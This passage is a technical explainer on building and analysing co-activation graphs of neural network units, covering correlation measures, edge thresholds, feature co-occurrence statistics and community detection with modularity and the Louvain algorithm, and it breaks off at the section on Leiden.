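# Graph analysis of neural network activations: what communities, centrality and clustering reveal about a network's task

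## Units, activations and graphs

Graph analysis of neural network activations is a set of methods for studying what a trained network has learned. A researcher runs many inputs through the network and records how strongly each of its internal parts responds. These parts become the nodes of a graph, and a link joins any two whose responses tend to vary together. The researcher then applies measures from network science, a field that developed around the study of social and biological networks. Some measures find tightly linked groups, some rank single nodes, and some describe the whole graph. The work belongs to interpretability research, which tries to explain how a network arrives at its outputs.

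### A small image classifier

The first example is a small network that Horta, Tiddi and colleagues (2021) trained for *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis*. It sorts pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures of clothing, into ten classes: T-shirt/top, trouser, pullover, dress, coat, sandal, shirt, sneaker, bag and ankle boot.

The network works in layers. A picture enters as 784 numbers, one per pixel. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before and computes new ones, and the parts that do the computing are the units. A unit in a fully connected layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. With the most common choice of function, which replaces negative totals with zero, the recipe is:

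z = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

a = max(0, z)

Here a₁ to aₖ are the outputs of the previous layer, w₁ to wₖ are the weights, b is the bias, and a is the unit's activation for that picture. *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* gives the same weighted sum in fuller notation. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs match the labels. The weights and biases then stay fixed, while the activations change with every picture.

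The Fashion-MNIST network has three convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers. A convolutional channel slides one small set of weights across the picture and produces a number at each position. Horta and colleagues average those numbers so that each channel, like the other units, has one activation per picture.

The last layer has ten output units, one per class, and the network's answer is the class whose unit has the largest value. The units between the input pixels and the output layer are hidden units, which have no assigned roles or labels. Horta and colleagues include the output units in the graph because their labels help interpret the hidden units. For example, if a hidden unit is close to "sandal" and "sneaker", that gives a small clue to its role.

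Running the dataset's 10,000 test pictures through the network gives each unit a list of 10,000 activations. These lists are the only data from the network needed to build a co-activation graph.

### A language model, and features in place of neurons

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is far smaller than most current language models but easy to describe. It reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores each of 50,257 possible tokens by how likely it is to come next. Its output therefore has no set of ten classes to use as reference points. Between input and output are twelve blocks, each of which includes a layer of 3,072 hidden units of the kind described above. The model computes activations at every token, so a passage of a thousand tokens gives each hidden unit a thousand activations.

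Single neurons in language models are often hard to interpret, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Many researchers therefore use sparse autoencoder features as their units. A sparse autoencoder is a second, separate network. It takes the list of activations at one place in the model, written x, and tries to rebuild it from a longer list of ingredients:

x ≈ d₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

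Each d is a direction in the space of activations, called a feature. Each f is that feature's activation, the amount of the direction present at the current token. Training penalises the autoencoder for reconstructing x inaccurately and for using many features at once, so nearly all the f's are zero at any given token. One feature might be active on French text and almost nowhere else.

Because a feature is inactive on most tokens, it is more natural to ask whether two features are active on the same tokens than whether their values rise and fall together. Training the autoencoder with a different size or penalty also gives a different set of features, so a graph of features depends partly on choices that have nothing to do with the language model.

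### Nodes, edges and degree

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each edge joining a pair of nodes. Edges can have a direction or not, and they can be simply present or absent or carry a number, the edge weight. Co-activation graphs are undirected and usually weighted: units are the nodes, and the weight of an edge measures how closely the activations of its two units go together. (The edge weight is a different thing from the trained connection weights w above. The shared word is unfortunate, but both uses are standard.)

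An adjacency matrix stores a whole graph as a table, with one row and one column per node and the edge weight in each cell. Here is an invented one for three hidden units, A, B and C, and the output unit for sandals:

| | A | B | C | Sandal | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| C | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Sandal | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |

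The table is symmetric because the link between A and B has the same weight in both directions. The diagonal is zero because researchers leave out the link from a unit to itself. The last column, which is not part of the matrix, gives each node's degree, here the sum of its edge weights. Some authors count edges instead, which gives B a degree of 3. Horta and colleagues add up the weights, while Horta's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks through Knowledge Extraction and Graph Analysis* (2023), describes degree as the number of edges. The two versions can rank nodes differently, so it helps to check which one a paper uses.

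Real graphs are much larger. Horta and colleagues' graph of MobileNetV2, an image classifier of moderate size, has 4,012 nodes. These form about eight million pairs, and the researchers kept 184,144 of them as edges after dropping the weakly correlated ones.

### From brain networks to artificial ones

The idea of linking units by their activity comes from neuroscience. *Brain connectivity* (Sporns, 2007) distinguishes three types of connectivity. Anatomical connectivity, which most later authors call structural, is the physical wiring, such as synapses between cells or fibre pathways between regions. Functional connectivity is statistical dependence between activity in one place and activity in another. Effective connectivity is causal interaction.

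Songdechakraiwut and Wu (2024), in *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks*, compare artificial networks with brains. The trained weights of an artificial network correspond to the fibres that diffusion MRI maps, and correlated activations correspond to what functional MRI measures. Functional MRI regularly finds brain regions that are active together without a direct fibre between them. Similarly, two units in the same fully connected layer have no weight between them, yet their activations may correlate almost perfectly because both receive input from the same previous layer. Two units joined by an edge in a co-activation graph may therefore only share a cause, with no signal passing between them.

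Every weight in an artificial network can be read, unlike in a brain, so a graph could be built from the weights instead of the activations. Horta's thesis gives two reasons not to do this. The weights alone do little to explain how the network decides, and he expects the network's rigid structure, in which layers only feed forward, to prevent graph methods from finding anything meaningful. The second reason seems too strong, since researchers can still look for groups in a layered graph. But the weight graph is the same whatever the input, so it can't show which units work together on the inputs the network actually receives.

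Horta and Mileo (2019) applied functional graphs to image classifiers in a workshop paper, *Towards explaining deep neural networks through graph analysis*. They ran two initial experiments. One used the graph to find the neurons that mattered most for predicting each class, and the other looked for groups of similar classes. In a longer 2021 paper with two more colleagues, they formally defined the graph and cited the functional graphs of neuroscience as their inspiration.

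The name "co-activation graph" can safely be dated to 2019, but the idea may well be older. In *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis*, Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues (2022) build a very similar object, which they call a functional graph. Their work extends two earlier papers that had applied the same topological tools to activations. Their aim, however, is to predict how much worse a network will do on new data than on its training data.

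Other names have since come into use. *Functional Network* (2022) uses "functional network" for a version with unweighted edges, while Songdechakraiwut and Wu use "functional connectome", as does *Connectome-Guided Automatic Learning Rates for Deep Networks* (2025). *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) keeps Horta and Mileo's term, "co-activation graph", and applies the method to networks that choose actions step by step instead of classifying images.

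### The hypothesis behind the method

The graph is useful here only if it is related to what the network learned. Horta and colleagues make this assumption explicit in their key hypothesis that the knowledge encoded in the co-activation graph reflects the knowledge the network acquired in training.

That hypothesis could be false. Pictures of shirts and pictures of coats have bright pixels in the same places, so units will respond to them similarly whether or not training had any effect. Untrained networks also produce correlated activations, and a community-finding algorithm will divide those up too, so finding communities in a graph is not evidence of learning. When Horta built the graph for an untrained MobileNetV2, each community mixed animals with vehicles, whereas the trained network's communities kept the two apart, which favours the hypothesis.

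Horta also ran a more direct test. For each class, he found the hidden units in the first fully connected layer that correlated most strongly with that class's output unit. This layer does not feed the output directly. He then switched those units on by hand and checked which class the network predicted. With the top seven units on, the Fashion-MNIST network predicted the expected class for all ten classes. In a similar network for handwritten digits, the procedure worked 80 per cent of the time.

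This is decent evidence that strong edges pick out units that influence the output. It is weaker evidence about how the network normally works, because switching on seven chosen units puts the network in a state that perhaps no real picture would cause. The units can push the answer towards "sandal", but they may not be what does so when the input is a real picture of a sandal.

### Three meanings of task-specific knowledge

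Another problem with the hypothesis is that the word "knowledge" is vague. A claim that a graph reveals what a network knows about its task may mean any of three things, each requiring different evidence.

It may mean *class similarity*, which is about which classes or tasks the network responds to in similar ways, such as shirts and coats. The graph can show this fairly directly, and so can the network's mistakes. Horta measured how much each pair of classes shared neighbouring units in the graph, then counted how often the network misclassified one as the other. Pairs with more overlap tended to be confused more often, but the relationship was loose. The rank correlation was 0.66 for clothing and 0.50 for digits, where 1 would mean that the two orderings agree perfectly.

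It may mean *dependence*, or which units the network needs to do the task. To test this, researchers must ablate the units (switch them off) and see whether performance suffers, because correlations alone can't establish dependence.

Or it may mean *recurring computation*, in which a group of units carries out the same step across many inputs, such as detecting sleeves wherever they appear. This is the most ambitious meaning and the closest to what people hope for when they talk about understanding a network. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (Aravind, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) uses this meaning when it proposes "functional ensembles" as units of computation in spiking networks, whose units communicate in discrete pulses. To support such a claim, a researcher would have to specify the step, show that the group performs it on new inputs, and show that other units do not.

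The Fashion-MNIST network shows why one meaning cannot be substituted for another. Horta and colleagues ran a community-finding algorithm on its graph, which divided the ten output units into three communities. T-shirt/top, pullover, coat and shirt fell into one, trouser and dress into another, and sandal, sneaker, bag and ankle boot into a third. Apart from the bag, a person might group the items the same way. These communities are good evidence of class similarity.

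High-degree units in this graph, the ones that correlate strongly with many others, are not always the units a network depends on most. Horta and colleagues removed units one after another, starting from either the highest or the lowest degree, and tracked the accuracy. Removing high-degree units first did more harm on MobileNetV2, while the order made little difference on the digit network. On the Fashion-MNIST network, removing low-degree units first did more harm.

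A hidden unit's degree need not match its importance to the network. Suppose two units are near copies of each other. They correlate almost perfectly, which raises the degree of both, but the network can still work if it loses either one. A unit that responds only to bags may correlate with hardly any others and still be indispensable. Horta and colleagues do not test this explanation.

The graph did help to find important units. Units with a higher PageRank, a score that also takes account of how important a node's neighbours are, tended to matter more in all three networks. But only removing the units showed that PageRank worked here and degree did not. A researcher could not have predicted this from the sensible clothing communities.

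The 2021 experiments do not address recurring computation. Horta and colleagues think it plausible that, in MobileNetV2, units for detecting animal parts sit in the animal community and units for vehicle parts in the vehicle community, but they leave the more rigorous evaluation this claim needs to future work. Similarly, the shoe community in the Fashion-MNIST graph may contain a group of units that detects soles, or it may contain units that just happen to be active when the picture is of a shoe.

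## How a co-activation graph is built

The usual method comes from Horta and colleagues, who record the activations, correlate every pair of units, and discard the weak correlations. Later papers mostly follow these steps but change the details, so two researchers who start from the same trained network can get quite different graphs.

### The original procedure

First, Horta and colleagues run the test pictures through the network and record one activation per unit per picture. For a convolutional channel, this is the average over positions. Most of MobileNetV2's layers are blocks of several convolutions in a row, and from each block they record only the output of the last convolution.

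The second step compares the units two at a time, using the Spearman rank correlation. This measure ignores the size of the activations and depends only on their order. Here are two invented units and five pictures:

| Picture | A's activation | A's rank | B's activation | B's rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
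| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.1 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 4 | 0.8 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4. With n = 5 pictures, the correlation is:

ρ = 1 − (6 × 4) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8

Identical orders would give 1, and opposite orders −1. If A's activation on the last picture were 900 instead of 9, the result would still be 0.8. Horta and colleagues chose this measure because they did not expect the relationships between units to be linear.

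The short formula works only when no two activations of a unit are equal. Many units output exactly zero on a large share of the pictures, so ties are common. The standard remedy is to give tied pictures the average of their ranks and compute an ordinary (Pearson) correlation on the ranks.

The third step removes every edge with a weight below 0.3, which also removes all the negative correlations. For MobileNetV2 this leaves about 2.3 per cent of the possible edges, or roughly 92 per unit.

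Horta and colleagues chose the 0.3 cut-off by trial, aiming to keep clear positive correlations without breaking the graph into separate pieces. This cut-off is much higher than statistical significance would require. With 10,000 pictures, the correlation between two unrelated units would usually fall within about 0.02 of zero, so the graph leaves out correlations of 0.1 even though they are much too large to blame on chance. Every unit needs at least one edge to keep the graph connected, so the unit whose strongest correlation is lowest limits how high the cut-off can be.

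### Pictures, prompts and tokens

For an image classifier, it is natural to treat each image as one observation. With text, there are more ways to define an observation, and the choice can change the sign of a correlation.

Suppose one unit in a language model responds to quotation marks and another to the word "said". Novels contain plenty of both and scientific papers contain few of either, so if a researcher averages each unit's activation over each document and correlates the averages across documents, the two units will correlate positively. If the researcher instead correlates the activations across the tokens of a single chapter of a novel, the correlation will be slightly negative, because no token is both a quotation mark and "said". A graph built from the document averages shows which units are active in the same kind of text, while a graph built from the chapter's tokens shows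 which units are active on the same tokens in that one prompt.

Most studies of language models fall somewhere in between. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) counts two sparse autoencoder features as occurring together if both are active somewhere in the same block of 256 tokens. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) counts a feature as present in a textbook sentence if its activation on any token exceeds a threshold set for that feature. It then uses the sentence results to build further graphs for paragraphs, subchapters and chapters. Larger units of text produce more co-occurrences, but each is weaker evidence that the features are related, since two features in the same chapter may be pages apart.

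### Negative correlations and scale

If one unit responds to animals, another responds to vehicles, and their correlation is −0.8, Horta and colleagues' cut-off leaves them unlinked. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, square every Spearman correlation, so the same pair gets a strong edge of 0.64, as it would if the correlation were +0.8. Their clustering method requires non-negative weights. Squaring also exaggerates differences, so a correlation of 0.9 gets nine times the weight of a correlation of 0.3, rather than three times.

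*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) keeps the signs of the correlations. This preserves the most information but limits the researcher to algorithms that can handle negative edges. A graph of squared correlations is still reasonable for finding units that carry information about one another, but its groups may contain units that are never active together. It is therefore probably a mistake to interpret such a group as units working together on the same input.

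Another choice is whether to adjust for how much each unit's activation varies. Correlation does this automatically, while covariance gives heavier edges to units with larger swings. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, try both. They note an argument that large variations matter more for learning, but don't want a few highly variable units to dominate a measure of the whole layer.

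Cosine similarity, another common measure, treats two units' activations as vectors and measures the angle between them. Unlike correlation, it does not subtract each unit's average first. For example, the lists 10, 11, 10, 11 and 11, 10, 11, 10 have a correlation of −1, because one rises whenever the other falls, but a cosine similarity of 0.995, because all the values are near 10. A cosine graph can therefore link two units merely because both are usually active, unless the researcher centres the activations first.

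### Which edges to keep

Instead of applying a fixed cut-off such as 0.3, some papers thin out the graph by keeping a set number or share of connections. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* keeps the 20 strongest correlations of each unit, positive or negative, in graphs of 4,096 units. This leaves between 0.5 and 1 per cent of the possible pairs, depending on how many pairs are in the top 20 of both units. *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps* (2022) keeps the most similar 7.5 per cent of pairs. If this leaves the graph in several pieces, the method joins each smaller piece to the largest one by connecting the most similar pair of units, one from each piece.

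A fixed cut-off can leave a unit with no edges if it correlates only weakly with every other unit. Keeping 20 edges per unit avoids this, but it gives an isolated unit 20 neighbours even if none of them resembles it. *Topographic Activation Maps* adds links because it uses the graph to place units on a two-dimensional map. Those added links would be a poor basis for claims about what the network has learned.

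### Counting joint appearances

With sparse features, or with a list of the most important units on each prompt, a researcher can simply count how often two units appear together. The raw count is misleading, because common units meet often by accident. Suppose two units each appear in 1,000 of 10,000 prompts. Each is present in a tenth of the prompts, so if they have nothing to do with each other, they should both be present in about a hundredth:

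expected joint count = (1,000 × 1,000) / 10,000 = 100

A count of 100 sounds like strong evidence of a connection and is no evidence at all. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, face this problem when they count units that matter together across ten million prompts. They replace the raw count with a z-score, a measure of how far it exceeds what the two units' frequencies would lead one to expect. The standard form is:

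z = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation

The standard deviation says how much the joint count would typically vary if each unit kept its total number of appearances but they fell on random prompts. For two units with n₁ and n₂ appearances in N prompts, it is the square root of n₁n₂(N − n₁)(N − n₂) / (N²(N − 1)). Here are three invented pairs, again with 10,000 prompts:

| Appearances of each unit | Expected joint count | Standard deviation | Observed joint count | z-score |
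|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 9 | 150 | 5.6 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 5 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 9.9 |

Five co-activations between rare units are more surprising than 150 between common ones. But a single co-activation between very rare units can produce the highest score of all, as the last row shows. Shilov and colleagues therefore keep an edge only if the z-score is at least 8 and the joint count is at least 5. Only the middle of these three pairs would qualify. They also remove 17 units that are among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts.

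One weakness of this correction is that a z-score grows with the amount of data. If two units each appear in a tenth of ten million prompts, they need to co-occur only 2.3 per cent more often than chance to reach a z-score of 8. A high z-score is strong evidence that an association exists, but the association may be very weak. Shilov and colleagues also use the z-score as the edge weight, so if their formula takes the standard form, some heavy edges may join units that appear in many prompts but are only weakly associated.

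### Graphs of sparse autoencoder features

Li and colleagues had the same need to turn counts into edge weights. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, and recorded which of about 16,000 features at one layer were active in each 256-token block. They then compared several measures of association. The Jaccard similarity is the number of blocks with both features divided by the number with at least one. The overlap coefficient divides by the number of blocks with the rarer feature instead. The simple matching coefficient is the share of blocks on which the features agree, whether both are present or both absent. The phi coefficient is an ordinary correlation computed on ones and zeros. (They also tried the Dice coefficient, which always ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard.)

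These measures can disagree badly. The pairs below are invented, with 10,000 blocks in total:

| Pair of features | Jaccard | Overlap | Simple matching | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, each in 1,000 blocks, together in 100 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0 |
| One in 50 blocks, always within the other's 1,000 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| Each in 1,000 blocks, together in 800 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
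| Unrelated, each in 10 blocks, never together | 0 | 0 | 0.998 | −0.001 |

Jaccard gives nearly the same score to a pair of unrelated features as to a pair in which a specific feature appears only where a broader one does. Simple matching gives its highest score to two rare features that never occur together, because both are absent almost everywhere. Phi gives sensible scores to all four pairs. It equals the z-score above divided by the square root of N − 1, so, unlike the z-score, it does not grow just because the researcher collects more text.

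On the real data, every one of these co-occurrence measures produced a group of features that are active on code and mathematics, though the finer boundaries between groups changed with the measure. Phi produced the groups that best matched the features' directions in activation space, but agreement with those directions is only one possible standard for choosing a measure.

A different approach builds a hierarchy from the counts. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, look for "feature families", each with a broad parent feature and several narrower children. Their data are embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise a text, for about 425,000 abstracts of papers in astronomy and computer science. They keep only features whose labels, written by a language model, predict well when the feature will be active. The rest of the procedure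 goes like this:

1. Count the abstracts in which features i and j are both active.
2. Divide by the number in which i is active. This gives the share of i's abstracts that also have j.
3. Drop values of 0.1 or less.
4. Build a maximum spanning tree, which links the features through the strongest remaining connections without forming any loops.
5. Point each link from the more common feature to the rarer one, and read off a family by following the arrows down from the top.
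6. Remove the parents and repeat, for three rounds in all, so that smaller families can appear. Merge duplicates.

The division in step 2 makes the relation asymmetric. If a feature appears in 50 abstracts, and all 50 also contain a feature that appears in 1,000, the share is 1 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. This suits a hierarchy, but the division corrects for only one feature's frequency. A feature active in more than a tenth of all abstracts would pass the 0.1 threshold with a typical unrelated feature by chance. It would also automatically become the parent, because step 5 defines the parent as the more common of the two. A parent may therefore be a broader concept or just a feature that is active on many abstracts.

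O'Neill and colleagues find that features within a family occur together more than features from different families. The median ratio is 5.1 for their smallest astronomy autoencoder but only 1.8 for their largest computer science one. Some excess is inevitable because the method forms families from strong co-occurrences. Between 23 and 41 per cent of features end up in a family with a reliable label, depending on the autoencoder and the subject.

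Near-duplicate features are also a problem for feature graphs, because a very heavy edge may join two copies of one concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) checks for them by measuring the Jaccard similarity between features that share a parent. In one autoencoder trained on CLIP, a model that links images and text, about 1,700 features had a similarity above 0.5 with their closest sibling. For DINO, an image model, the number was about 700. Counting how often features occur together did not work for another of the paper's autoencoders, because its features occurred together too rarely to form a graph.

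### Weight graphs and attribution graphs

Several other graphs of neural networks have similar names and look much the same when drawn, but their edges measure different things.

| Graph | What an edge measures | Inputs needed | Links within a layer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-activation graph | How closely two units' activations go together | Many | Yes |
| Weight graph | The size of the trained weight between two units | None | No |
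| Activation graph | A trained weight times the sending unit's activation | One | No |
| Attribution graph | How a small change in one feature would affect a later one | One | No |
| Co-attribution graph | How often two units both matter for the output | Many | Yes |

Hod and colleagues build weight graphs and co-activation graphs from the same networks, which makes the contrast easy to see. In the weight graph, the edge between two units is the absolute value of the weight that connects them. For two convolutional channels, it is the sum of the absolute values of the small grid of weights between them. Edges exist only between adjacent layers. The co-activation graph can link any two units, so it is much denser. (The comparison of both graphs with random groupings comes in a later section.)

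*MAGDiff* (2023) builds what it calls an "activation graph" for a single input by multiplying each weight by the activation of the unit that sends the signal. The graph shows how much signal each connection carried for that input, but not which units tend to be active together.

An attribution graph estimates how much one feature influences another, so its edges have a direction, unlike those in a co-activation graph. In the version that *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studies, an edge is the derivative of one feature's score with respect to an active feature in the previous layer. It predicts how a small change in the earlier feature would affect the later one. This prediction is limited because the graph assumes that the same features stay active after the change. When Li set one feature to zero, the set of active features at the next layer changed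 in 74 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the pair of autoencoders.

Shilov and colleagues combine attribution with counting. On each prompt, they score every unit in the layers they study by multiplying its activation h by a gradient and ignoring the sign:

score = |h × ∂ log p / ∂h|

Here p is the probability of the model's top prediction for the next token. The gradient measures how sensitive p is to the unit's activation, so a very active unit scores low if changing its activation would not affect p. The five highest-scoring units in each layer count as present, and two units get an edge if they are present together much more often than expected by chance. This is a co-attribution graph, since a unit can be highly active on a prompt and still not count as present.

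The choice makes a large difference. In a smaller trial with one million prompts, Shilov and colleagues measured the share of held-out prompts on which at least one group of units passed their intervention tests. Groups based on the score above passed on 9.9 per cent. Picking the top five units by activation alone lowered the figure to 2.7 per cent, slightly below the 2.9 per cent they got by shuffling units between the score-based groups. This is rather discouraging for graphs built from activation alone, but the shuffled groups had an advantage because attribution had already selected their units. The trial is also weak evidence about correlation graphs like Horta and colleagues', which use every activation and not just the top five.

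### Correlation through a shared input

The most serious problem with a co-activation graph is the one that came up in the comparison with brains: an edge may reflect only a shared cause. A small calculation shows how heavy such an edge can be. Suppose the activations of two units in the same layer are:

a = s + e₁

b = s + e₂

Suppose two units have activations s + e₁ and s + e₂, where s is a signal that both receive from the previous layer, and e₁ and e₂ are unrelated to s and to each other. If s has a variance of 4 and each e has a variance of 1, the Pearson correlation between the units is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. The correlation is real, but switching off the first unit would not change the second, so the 0.8 edge between them doesn't show what an intervention would do.

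The shared cause can be as broad as the class of the picture. Suppose one unit in the Fashion-MNIST network detects soles and another detects heels. Each is on for 90 per cent of shoe pictures and 10 per cent of all others, and within each of these two groups the units are on or off independently of each other. Because three of the ten classes are shoes, the units have a correlation of 0.6 across the whole test set, twice Horta and colleagues' cut-off. This correlation comes entirely from combining the two groups, since it is zero within each.

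Correlating the units separately within each class would reveal the shared cause in this example, but it would not rule out others, such as the brightness of the picture or the angle of the shoe. Correlations between units in different layers are even harder to interpret, because one unit may influence the other while both also respond to the same input, and the correlation combines the two effects in a single number.

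Lange and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the choice of similarity measure matters in practice. They trained small fully connected networks and grouped the hidden units in each layer using two kinds of measure. "Upstream" measures compare how units respond to inputs, using either the covariance of their activations or their sensitivity to changes in the input. "Downstream" measures compare how units affect the network's output or its error. The two upstream measures usually produced groups that agreed well, as did the two downstream measures, but there was little agreement between upstream and downstream groups.

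Correlation is an upstream measure, meaning that it compares how units respond to inputs rather than how they affect the output. Lange and colleagues' experiments do not establish that their result holds for larger networks. If it does, units in the same group of a co-activation graph respond similarly but often play different roles in producing the answer. This would barely weaken claims about which classes the network treats alike, but it would make it hard to claim that a group of units performs a computation together.

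### Sensitivity to the threshold, pooling and inputs

Horta and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the threshold and suggest using the distribution of edge weights to choose it, but they don't measure its effect. The four-unit graph from the first section shows how the threshold can change a ranking. With a cut-off of 0.3, all the edges remain and unit B has the highest degree, 1.7 against 1.4 for unit A. With a cut-off of 0.45, B loses its edge to C, which leaves C with no edges and lowers B's degree to 1.3, so A ranks first. If a paper reports a ranking at only one threshold, readers can't tell whether a different threshold would change it.

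Pooling averages a channel's activations over positions, which discards information about where the channel responds. A channel that responds strongly in one corner can have the same average as one that responds weakly everywhere. A detector for left sleeves and one for right sleeves may correlate almost perfectly after averaging, although they respond at different places. Horta and colleagues also name this loss as a limitation, and suggest giving each channel several nodes for different parts of the picture. That would keep the positions separate but make the graph much larger.

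Hod and colleagues instead pool by summing the absolute values at all positions. They also record activations before the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, because a strongly negative value may carry information about the absence of a feature. For convolutional channels, summing absolute values works against this choice, because a channel that is strongly negative everywhere then looks the same as one that is strongly positive everywhere.

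The choice of inputs may matter most, since it can change the graph without any change to the network. If only 5 per cent of the pictures in the sample are shoes, the correlation between the sole and heel units from the earlier example drops from 0.6 to 0.25, and a cut-off of 0.3 removes the edge between them. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* makes this dependence explicit by defining every edge weight for a particular set of inputs.

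Shilov and colleagues report that the groups they find depend on the data used to build the graph. A mechanism may go unnoticed because too few prompts call for it. To their ten million general prompts, they added about half a million from smaller sources, chosen to bring out behaviours they already expected small groups of units to produce. This is sensible if the aim is to find as many groups as possible, but it means the number of groups per behaviour partly reflects which prompts the researchers chose.

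## Finding communities in the graph

A graph of several thousand units is too large to read edge by edge, so researchers usually divide it into communities, groups of units more strongly connected with one another than with the rest. This definition is too loose to compute, so each algorithm uses its own exact rule. Two algorithms can therefore divide the same graph differently, and both divisions can be correct under their own rules.

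### Connected components

The simplest rule puts two units in the same group if a path of edges connects them. These groups are called connected components. The four-unit graph from the first section is one component, but with a cut-off of 0.45, unit C becomes a component of its own.

Components are quick to compute, and every graph has exactly one set of them. But a single edge is enough to join two large groups into one component. Two triangles joined by one edge, for example, form a single component, although most people would see two groups. Horta and colleagues' cut-off keeps the graph in one piece, so computing its components reveals nothing about its structure.

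### Modularity

Modularity gives every possible division of a graph a score, and the best division is the one with the highest score. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, write it as a sum over the communities s:

Q = Σₛ [ lₛ/L − (dₛ/2L)² ]

L is the number of edges in the graph, lₛ is the number inside community s, and dₛ is the sum of the degrees of its nodes. The first term is the share of all edges that lie inside the community. The second is the expected share if the edges were rewired at random while every node kept its degree. Each of an edge's two ends would land in the community with probability dₛ/2L, so the second term is the square of that probability.

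Call the nodes of the first triangle A, B and C, and those of the second D, E and F, with the joining edge between C and D. There are 7 edges. Each triangle contains 3 of them and has a total degree of 7, so the natural division scores:

Q = 2 × [ 3/7 − (7/14)² ] = 6/7 − 1/2 ≈ 0.357

Other divisions do worse:

| Division | Share of edges inside | Expected share | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC and DEF | 0.857 | 0.500 | 0.357 |
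| AB and CDEF | 0.714 | 0.592 | 0.122 |
| All six together | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each node alone | 0 | 0.173 | −0.173 |

The second term stops the algorithm from putting everything in one community. With a single community, every edge falls inside it, but that would also be true if the edges were rewired at random.

For a weighted graph, total edge weights replace edge counts. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* uses this version, with correlations as the weights. Random rewiring is a questionable baseline for correlations because they constrain one another in ways that separate edges do not. A later section covers null models suited to correlations.

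Negative correlations need a different formula, because in ordinary modularity an edge is a reason to put two units in the same community. *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte, 2023), a review of the field, describes one solution, which is to split the graph into one with the positive edges and one with the negative edges. The algorithm then looks for the division that maximizes the positive graph's modularity minus the negative graph's, so that positive edges fall mostly inside communities and negative edges mostly between them.

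### The Louvain algorithm

Six nodes can be divided into groups in 203 ways, and twenty nodes in about 52 trillion. Checking every division is therefore hopeless, and no known algorithm finds the best one quickly on every graph. Most researchers settle for a good division found by the Louvain algorithm, which Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008) introduced in the original *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*. It works like this:

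1. Put every node in a community of its own.
2. Take one node out of its community and calculate how much Q would rise if it joined the community of each of its neighbours. Put it where the rise is largest, or back where it was if no move would raise Q.
3. Do this for every node in turn, going round as often as necessary, until a full round moves nothing.
4. Collapse each community into a single node. Add up the edges between two communities to get the weight of the new edge, and turn the edges inside a community into a loop from the new node to itself.
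5. Repeat from step 2 on the smaller graph until Q stops rising.

The calculation in step 2 is cheap. If a lone node of degree k has e edges to a community whose degrees add up to d, joining it changes Q by:

ΔQ = e/L − kd/(2L²)

On the two triangles, node A can join B for a gain of 0.102 or C for a gain of 0.082. The gain from C is smaller because C has a higher degree, so an edge to it counts for less. A joins B, B stays, and C joins them both. D gains most by joining E or F, which tie, so suppose it joins E. E then leaves D to join F, which gives a larger gain. D is alone until the next round, when it joins E and F. Each triangle is now one community, and Q is 0.357.

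The algorithm then collapses each triangle into one node. Merging the two would lower Q by 0.357, so it stops.

The result can depend on the order in which the algorithm visits the nodes. If E had come first, it would have joined F straight away. The final division of this graph would be the same, but on larger graphs different orders can lead to different divisions, and most implementations choose the order at random. In preliminary tests, Blondel and colleagues found that the order had no significant effect on the modularity reached. The divisions may still have differed, since two quite different divisions can have nearly the same modularity.

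Louvain also produces a hierarchy, because each round of collapsing gives a coarser division. In a well-known network of 34 karate club members, the first pass gave six communities and the second gave four. The algorithm is fast as well. In 2008 it divided a web graph of 118 million nodes in 152 minutes, and graphs of neural networks are usually far smaller.

### What Leiden repairs

Louvain can return a community whose parts are not connected to each other. Suppose a node is the only link between two halves of its community, and the algorithm moves it to another community that has grown. Moving any one of the remaining nodes may not improve the partition, so they all stay. The algorithm then collapses the two halves into a single node and can no longer separate them.

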